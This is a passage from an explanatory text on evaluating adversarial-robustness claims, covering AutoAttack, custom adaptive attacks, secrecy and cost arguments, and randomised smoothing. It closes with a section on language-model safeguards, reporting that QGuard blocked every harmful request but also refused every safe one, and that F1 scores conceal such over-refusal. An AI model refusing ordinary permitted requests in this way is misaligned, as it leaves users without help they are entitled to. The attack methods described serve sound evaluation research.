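The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, and stronger attacks broke all 13. In one case the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to normalisation layers that kept changing during the evaluation. They froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, after which the attack passed every time. It lowered the original defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

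Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the planted example was too easy to find, since random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so on pictures the model had got wrong, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this error, because the modified model always labels the original picture correctly.

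Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version and a planted example that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The new attack scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

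## Moving from standard attacks to an attack built for the defence

An evaluator usually starts with general-purpose attacks, because they take little effort to run and give figures that readers can compare across models. These attacks can fail against a defence that does something their designers didn't foresee. The evaluator then has to build an attack for that defence.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes any model look more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

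1. AutoPGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. AutoPGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, instead of the most harmful one within the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, the gradient-free search described earlier, with 5,000 queries.

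AutoPGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a 100-step run, the paper's formula has it check its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The search therefore covers a wide area first, then narrows.

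The DLR loss deals with the rounding problem that left the ballot-paper classifiers without a gradient. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score (logit) for class i and pᵢ the probability it assigns to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network is so confident that the probability of every other class rounds to 0, every term is zero and the attack can't move. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which changes none of the answers. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top class has a probability of 87%. With scores of 500, 300 and 100, its probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic can't represent. The DLR loss divides by a difference between scores, so the multiplier cancels out:

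$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The loss is −0.5 for both sets of scores above, and it is positive only when the network is wrong. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, AutoPGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with DLR.

The four attacks fail on different models. In the table, the CIFAR-10 budgets are about 8/255 and the MNIST budget is 0.3. The *k*-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero.

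| Model | Clean | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.40% |
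| New training loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.40% |

FAB had no effect on *k*-Winners-Take-All, and cross-entropy had almost none on the last network, but at least one attack worked well on each model. AutoPGD with DLR was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any model. The other three attacks were up to 89, 59 and 70 points behind.

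Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also lowered the published figures for all nine randomised models, seven of them by more than 10 points. Some corrections reversed rankings. For example, one network's accuracy under attack fell from a published 68.7% to 36.45%, below that of a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

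Those scores reflect how researchers tested defences up to 2020, before anyone could have designed a defence with AutoAttack in mind. Designers now know the test in advance, so passing it is weaker evidence of robustness than it would have been then. Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on 1,000 images. The model still classifies 560 correctly under the first attack and 520 under the second, but only 500 under both. Its adversarial accuracy is 50%. The average of the two results, 54%, is wrong, and so is the lower one, 52%, because the attacker may use whichever attack works on each image. If xᵢᵃ is the version of image i that attack a produced, then

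$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^a)=y_i\big]$$

In this example the weaker attack still succeeds on 20 images that the stronger one missed. The two averages aren't enough to calculate the 50%, because anywhere from 80 to 520 images could have survived both attacks. The evaluator therefore has to record each attack's result on each image.

AutoAttack combines its results this way. Croce and colleagues explain in the RobustBench paper that it runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which gives the same result with less computation. Combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy by a few points even when their averages are similar. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 29.10% under FAB and 29.73% under AutoPGD with DLR, but 26.93% under the combination.

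Randomised models need more care because they may misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next. Croce and Hein ran each attack's images through the model five times and chose, for each image, the attack with the best average. Choosing the worst single run would have counted the model's random mistakes as successful attacks.

### Which defences the standard suite can judge

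RobustBench accepts only models for which it expects AutoAttack to be reliable. It has three rules:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero.
- The model must give the same output every time for the same input.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an input.

These rules exclude most of the obfuscating designs described earlier, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the model can give different answers for the same input.

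Exclusion doesn't mean that a defence is weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their rules may bias the ranking. They chose reliable results over an open competition, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded models. Until then, an AutoAttack figure for an excluded defence is only a starting point, and the evaluator also needs the gradient remedies described earlier and often a new loss.

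*k*-Winners-Take-All satisfies all three rules, but Square Attack still lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. It also warns when a model breaks one of the three rules.

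In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found out why the gradients had failed. They plotted the loss near an unaltered image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps where the set of winning units changed. The gradient at a point describes only the stretch around it, so they instead estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations, which smoothed out the jumps. This attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on the version of the defence they tested, which also used adversarial training.

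### Dummy classes

A newer defence satisfies all three rules and still gets a much higher score than it should. It adds K outputs to a K-class classifier, giving each real class a "dummy" partner. The network learns to put clean pictures in the real class and attacked ones in its dummy partner. The system reports "dummy cat" as "cat", so an attack that moves a picture from "cat" to "dummy cat" doesn't change the reported class.

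In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that AutoAttack overestimates this defence's robustness because its attacks have the wrong goal. Suppose the scores are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". A standard attack tries to make any other output beat "cat". It can do this by lowering "cat" to 2 and raising "dummy cat" to 5, which the training has made easy. But the final answer changes only if another class beats both "cat" and "dummy cat".

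The new attack, DAWA, works against both outputs at once. With y as the correct class and y + K as its dummy partner, it raises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss on rescaled scores. The weight α directs most of the effort at whichever of the two outputs is currently higher. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of the paper's tests, α is 0.88 at the start of the example and 0.002 once "dummy cat" has taken the lead. An abrupt switch between the two outputs worked less well than this gradual one.

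The table gives results at 8/255 for three training methods combined with dummy classes.

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
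| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first row, but the table, the abstract and the main text agree on the figures above.)

On the first network, DAWA outperformed AutoAttack's 4,900 steps after only three, so more computation would not have solved the problem. The defence may even have been less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The comparison is rough because the networks come from different experiments and faced different attacks, but it suggests that the dummy classes reduced robustness while raising clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, they had appeared to improve both.

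### Purification with generative models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early attempts to clean a picture before classifying it. Many newer defences of this kind use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a realistic picture through many small steps. The defence adds noise to the picture to drown out the attacker's alteration, then runs the model to remove the noise. This makes the system random and very deep, so RobustBench's rules exclude it.

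Kassis and colleagues found in 2025, according to Talluri, that the robustness of these defences collapses under a correct test. Earlier evaluations had used approximate gradients through the denoising steps and too few random draws. The defence failed even when it purified a picture several times and took a majority vote. A rough gradient had been enough to break PixelDefend, but here the exact gradient mattered. So when an attack with approximate gradients fails, the approximation may be the reason.

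Tramèr and colleagues measured how averaging gradients affects an attack on ME-Net, an older defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its inventors had attacked it with BPDA and several restarts, but had not averaged over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced that test, then averaged 40 gradients at each step.

| ME-Net on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | BPDA | BPDA with averaged gradients |
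|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone leaves the same kind of network with over 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. An attack using a more faithful gradient, which approximated only the reconstruction step and not the random deletion, did slightly worse, so the improvement here comes from the averaging.

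In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a new purification defence that uses a model that fills in hidden patches of a picture. They found that adversarial alterations disturb how this model relates the patches to one another, so their defence adjusts each picture to reduce the disturbance. They report the best results so far on four image collections. But the defence solves an optimisation problem for every picture, which RobustBench's third rule excludes. Before relying on the results, readers should check how the attacks computed gradients through this optimisation and whether they averaged over any random choices.

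### Designing an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of all 13. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own, so calling an attack "adaptive" does little to guarantee that it tests a defence well. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to cover different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail.

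None of the attacks needed new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and the code to find out which part of the defence it relied on most. One classifier computed each class's score from four terms, but only one term differed much between classes, so they attacked that term. They then wrote a loss for the complete system, including any preprocessing or detector, and ran plain gradient descent on it. They added complications only when the simple version failed, because a simple attack is easier to debug.

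#### An ensemble with error-correcting codes

One of the 13 defences trains several networks that each answer 0 or 1 for every picture. Each class has its own code of zeros and ones, and the system picks the class whose code is closest to the networks' answers. The inventors hoped that an alteration that fooled one network wouldn't fool the others, and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

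The inventors' own results suggested that their attack was too weak. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, accuracy was still nearly 40%, although turning every image into a grey square would have cut it to 10%. The inventors had cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. The system passed the networks' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms before the attack computed its loss, and the rounding errors ruined the gradient. They removed these steps for the attack and used a loss based on the difference between scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that appeared along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

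Most of the drop came from repairing the gradient, not from the 45 runs per picture. Adding restarts to the original attack would have repeated the same failure.

#### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd* defends a classifier with a detector. It adds random noise to a picture many times and measures how far the predicted class leads each other class, with and without the noise. The inventors had noticed that this lead changes little for normal pictures and a lot for adversarial ones. For a rival class i, the detector computes

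$$\underbrace{(z_y-z_i)\text{ without noise}}_{\text{confidence}}\;-\;\underbrace{\text{average of }(z_y-z_i)\text{ with noise}}_{\text{resistance to noise}}$$

where y is the class the network predicts, which may be wrong. It rejects the picture if the difference exceeds a threshold for any rival class. These invented leads, with a threshold of 4, show why standard attacks get caught:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Difference | Result |
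|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| From PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Rejected |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest alteration | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 | Rejected |
| Built to resemble a normal picture | 8 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD makes the network far too confident in the wrong answer. An attack that minimises the change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise reverses the answer. The detector's inventors had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD over the noise. This made the wrong answer more resistant to noise but left the network's confidence abnormally high. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

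The attacker actually needs a picture that the network treats like a normal member of another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered picture x_t from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that all the scores of the altered picture x′ came close to those of x_t. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A more expensive version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When they averaged the new loss over the noise, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the normal pictures it rejects by mistake.

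The inventors used the right technique to handle randomness but applied it to the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching scores is hard against adversarially trained networks, so this attack would probably fail if the detector protected such a network, and that combination would need its own evaluation.

### Choosing a loss and deciding when to stop

A good loss rises whenever the attack gets closer to success and reaches its maximum only when the attack succeeds. A third defence shows how a reasonable-looking loss can fall short. It uses an ordinary classifier and one detector per class. If the classifier answers "dog", the "dog" detector must agree or the system rejects the picture. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. That could be the "horse" detector when the classifier had answered "dog",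 and raising its score then used up the attack's budget without helping it succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the target class in advance. For each wrong class, they made the classifier output that class and then raised the score of that class's detector. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For a version of the defence that used only the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%.

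They stopped there even though neither figure was close to zero, and explained why. The defence had no component likely to mask gradients, and the attack was simple enough that a programming error was unlikely. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The 11% and 37% are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but readers can see how hard the attackers tried.

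Writing down a stopping rule before the attack starts helps, because someone testing their own defence has a reason to stop while adversarial accuracy is still high. The rule might be to continue until doubling both steps and restarts changes that accuracy by less than one percentage point and the checks in the previous section raise no warning.

An evaluator can also stop once an attack lowers the defended model's accuracy to about that of the same model without the defence. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, was claimed to have about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 43.9%, while the same network without the blending had 42.5%. They ran no further attacks because of the computation required, and didn't need to, since almost none of the claimed benefit remained.

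### Can adaptive attacks be compared?

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that the result depends on who carries them out. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy under attack and another keeps 30%, the second may be weaker or may have faced a better attacker. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and concluded that researchers needed a test with nothing to tune. For defences outside RobustBench's rules, Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works across different designs.

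Tramèr and colleagues reply that no fixed test can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The dummy-class defence, which appeared in 2024, is an example. They also point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many defences, such as those with detectors. Four defences were tested both by them and by Croce and Hein. AutoAttack only partly broke two of these, while a custom attack broke both completely.

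But a custom attack isn't always stronger. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised models by averaging 20 gradients per step. On 1,000 images, it reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained ME-Net to 26.3%, compared with 32% under the custom attack of Tramèr and colleagues. The custom attack was stronger against the version with ordinary training, reducing accuracy to 15%, compared with 18.2% under the adapted AutoAttack.

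An evaluator should run both kinds of test and combine the results image by image. The standard suite gives a figure that readers can compare with other models, and the combined result gives the tightest bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench publishes both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For its top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points. This isn't surprising, because these were adversarially trained networks without extra components and the additional attack was similar to AutoAttack, whereas the gap matters most when a defence adds something new.

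Researchers can standardise the comparison of attacks more easily than the attacks themselves. AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks gradient attacks by how close each comes to the best result that any tested attack achieved on the same models. Every attack gets the same maximum number of passes through the model, so a slow attack can't rank higher just by running longer. The ranking helps an evaluator choose which attack to start with and avoid faulty implementations. But the best attack on ordinary robust models may still optimise the wrong objective for a dummy-class defence.

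Language-model agents might eventually make custom attacks less work to write. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 13% figure may be far too low today.

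## When secrecy, randomness or attack cost can count as protection

Researchers who test a defence with custom attacks assume the attacker knows how it works. Designers sometimes reply that a real attacker wouldn't have the code, couldn't predict the random draws, or wouldn't find the attack worth the time it takes. Each reply can support a robustness claim, but usually a narrower one than the designer made.

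### What a defender may keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, a defender can rely on the secrecy of a replaceable key but not on the secrecy of the design. If a bank's encryption key leaks, the bank can generate another in less than a second and keep using the same method. But if attackers learn the hidden preprocessing step that a company's classifier depends on, every copy of the classifier is vulnerable, and the company has to invent, train and test a new defence. Designs also leak more easily than keys, since employees, contractors and anyone who takes the product apart may learn them.

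Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even when the attacker sees only outputs. They do accept a small amount of secret information if the defender can efficiently generate a new secret when the old one leaks, and if an attacker who queries the system cannot extract anything about the secret.

One of their examples is a defence that adds the same secret list of random numbers to the network's output for every picture. Suppose the attacker runs a copy of the network on one picture and gets scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0, while the defended system returns 5.4, 2.9 and 1.2. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the secret list, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, which the attacker can then use for any other picture. The defender can easily draw a new list, but the attacker needs only one more query to find it.

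Randomness that the system redraws for each input meets both conditions, because the secret changes every time and earlier answers reveal nothing about the next draw. The attacker may still know the distribution, and the threat model should include this.

The random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues met both conditions for an acceptable secret, yet an attack that averaged over the random draws reduced its accuracy to zero. An encryption key has to be guessed exactly, but an alteration that fools a classifier under a few dozen draws will usually fool it under the next one too, so the attacker never has to learn the draw. Carlini and colleagues warn that even an exponentially large number of possible draws may not make the attack much harder. They suggest first attacking a version with the randomness fixed. If that attack fails, something other than the randomness stopped it, and the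 evaluator should repair the attack before switching the randomness back on.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The weights can still be kept secret, but this gives limited protection. The owner can replace leaked weights by retraining, but adversarial examples made on the old network often work on the new one too. In the transfer test on the network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was only about 14 points higher when the attacker used a separately trained copy instead of the network itself. A company that retrained after a leak would gain roughly that much accuracy against PGD, because the attacker would still have the old network.

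### Whether a slow attack counts

Athalye and colleagues also reject attack time as evidence of robustness. If generating an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another that is otherwise equally robust, they argue, the second is no more robust. This follows from the definition of true robust accuracy, which depends on whether a harmful alteration exists within the budget, not on how long it takes to find. They object to threat models that limit the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, and Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

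A measured attack time is also only an upper bound on the time an attacker needs, because a faster method may exist. Xie and colleagues and the PixelDefend paper both described a full attack as requiring too much computation, but EOT and BPDA later made the most demanding part unnecessary.

Cryptography does rely on attacks needing too much computation, but the amounts are far larger than for classifier defences. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender. An attack on a classifier that takes one machine ten days takes a thousand machines about a quarter of an hour. Cryptographers also have evidence from years of public attempts to find a faster method, whereas the designer of a new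 classifier defence usually has only the running times of the attacks in one paper.

### The case from real attackers

Security engineers nevertheless count attack cost as protection. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) start from the view that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of a defence is to make success require more resources. They looked for gradient attacks outside the laboratory and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. They found that most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and that a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

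This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The 9,000 pages were close to the detector's decision boundary, so they wouldn't have included an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winning team last, so an attack that uses fewer queries may take more human time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

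Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use a stop sign to make the economic argument. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could compute a subtle alteration and hope it works in every light and from every angle, but knocking the sign over always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They also note that companies often deploy malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. Such a detector can still be useful if attackers have little to gain from evading it, or if it relies on features that are hard to change.

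The stop sign example also weakens the defender's case, because real attackers don't keep to a distance budget. Pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will accept a worse picture. A designer who cites real attackers to justify testing a defence with a weak attack should therefore drop the distance budget as well.

Athalye and colleagues are right that an attacker's patience and habits don't matter to a claim that a model keeps 70% accuracy within a budget. The economic argument is relevant to whether a defence is worth having, and to claims limited to a particular kind of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*,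 conclude that many threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better. They also describe cases that do need a robust model.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection, which looks for hostile traffic. An attacker normally has no access to the detector's gradients and no way to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. These are sensible reasons to forgo a resource-intensive defence against gradient attacks, but they are not evidence that a detector would withstand such an attack, and the first two would disappear if a copy of the detector leaked. The paper describes blind alterations, which need neither a model nor queries, as the more practical attack, so an evaluator who accepts its argument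 should test the detector against them.

### Making a cost claim testable

"Attacks on our system are impractical" can't be tested, because it sets no limits within which someone could try. An invented claim that does set limits might state that a system keeps at least 70% accuracy on 1,000 named test pictures against an attacker who

- may change each pixel value by up to 8/255,
- knows the architecture and the training algorithm but not the weights,
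- sees only the predicted label, and
- sends at most 1,000 queries per picture.

Any attack that stays within these limits and leaves 69% accuracy refutes the claim. The claim doesn't limit how much computing attackers use, because the defender can't control what they do on their own machines, though the defender can count their queries.

The query limit needs a mechanism to enforce it. If a service allows each account 100 queries a day, Square Attack's 5,000 queries would take one account 50 days, or 50 accounts one day. The limit therefore adds roughly the price of 50 accounts to a one-day attack. Facebook's spam filter instead makes each query less useful. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, its first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, and its verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer learns little from it.

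A query limit doesn't hinder a transfer attack, which needs no queries before the final submission, so the evaluation has to include a transfer attack. Every query-based attack should get the same query allowance, as in the AttackBench ranking by Cinà and colleagues. The allowance should also be the same for each defence being compared.

Human effort is harder to put into a claim. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that the optimisation takes little effort and that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. But attackers can share such a tool. Athalye and colleagues released code for their attacks on all seven obfuscating defences, so the next attacker could start from that code. An estimate of effort should include its date and whether the attacker starts from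 nothing.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first. A defender who keeps updating a system can collect examples of an attack and train on them, as long as the attack doesn't depend on the current model. The defender's claim of protection then depends on how much damage attackers do before each update, which accuracy under attack on a fixed model doesn't measure.

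### Noise that comes with a proof

The random defences described so far use noise to make an attack harder to compute. Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that no attack within a certain distance can work. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g, which gives the answer that f would give most often if someone added random noise to the picture again and again:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

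Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the answer. If f gives its most common answer with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then g keeps that answer under every alteration with an ℓ2 length below

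$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it must cover the worst case, which is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, this boundary is 0.64 from the picture, with 90% of the original cloud on the correct side. After a shift of 0.3, about 75% of the cloud is still on the correct side, and the share falls to one half at 0.64. Any other f with the same p keeps at least as much of the cloud on the correct side, so the correct answer keeps its majority for any shift smaller than 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

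This argument doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it holds whether or not gradients are useful, and even if the attacker knows f, σ and the whole procedure. Adding the same noise once per image and reporting accuracy under PGD would give no such guarantee.

#### Estimating the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each picture:

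1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p from the count, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the candidate appears 90,000 times in 100,000, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. If it appears 90 times in 100, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38.

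A picture counts towards certified accuracy at a given radius if the procedure returns the correct answer and a radius at least that large. The guarantee is probabilistic, since each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures, so they would get at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The small sample adds more uncertainty, about four percentage points either way for a certified accuracy near 50%.

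| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

(The paper also lists 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. This looks like a misprint, because at that noise level 100,000 draws can't certify a radius above about 1.9 even if they all agree.)

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides detail that f uses, so clean accuracy falls. The undefended Inception-v3 that Athalye and colleagues used had 78.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 11 points higher than the least noisy classifier in the table and 34 points higher than the noisiest. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The table shows how the trade-off works, but it dates from 2019 and doesn't show what the best current methods can certify.

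#### What the certificate leaves open

The proof is for ℓ2 distance and guarantees very little under ℓ∞. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a certificate with radius 0.5 covers changes of only up to about a third of one 8-bit step.

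The certificate also describes an ideal g, while a working system must estimate g's answer from a limited number of draws. Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain when the vote is too close. On unaltered ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by altering pictures so that the correct answer gets barely more than half the votes. The ideal g still gives the correct answer for these pictures, but the working system abstains, so certified accuracy overstates the system's accuracy under attack if abstentions count as errors. The draws also have to be fresh, because an attacker who knew them in advance could choose a picture for which they were misleading.

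Certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card Cohen and colleagues used, while a prediction from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs apply only to the pictures tested. The 49% is an estimate for future pictures, each of which would need its own 110 seconds of certification.

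## Reporting the robustness of language-model safeguards

QGuard is a safeguard that checks each request before a chatbot answers it. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) tested it on a mixture of harmful and safe requests. It blocked every harmful request, but it also refused every safe one. Like the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture, it resists attacks only because it treats every input the same way.

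A common summary score makes this hard to see. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful requests that the safeguard flags. If a share p of the test requests are harmful, a safeguard that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

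With equal numbers of harmful and safe requests, a safeguard that refuses everything has an F1 score of 0.67, the same as QGuard's. HiddenDetector let 6% of the harmful requests through and refused 71% of the safe ones, and it scored only 0.71. If nine requests in ten were harmful, refusing everything would score 0.95.

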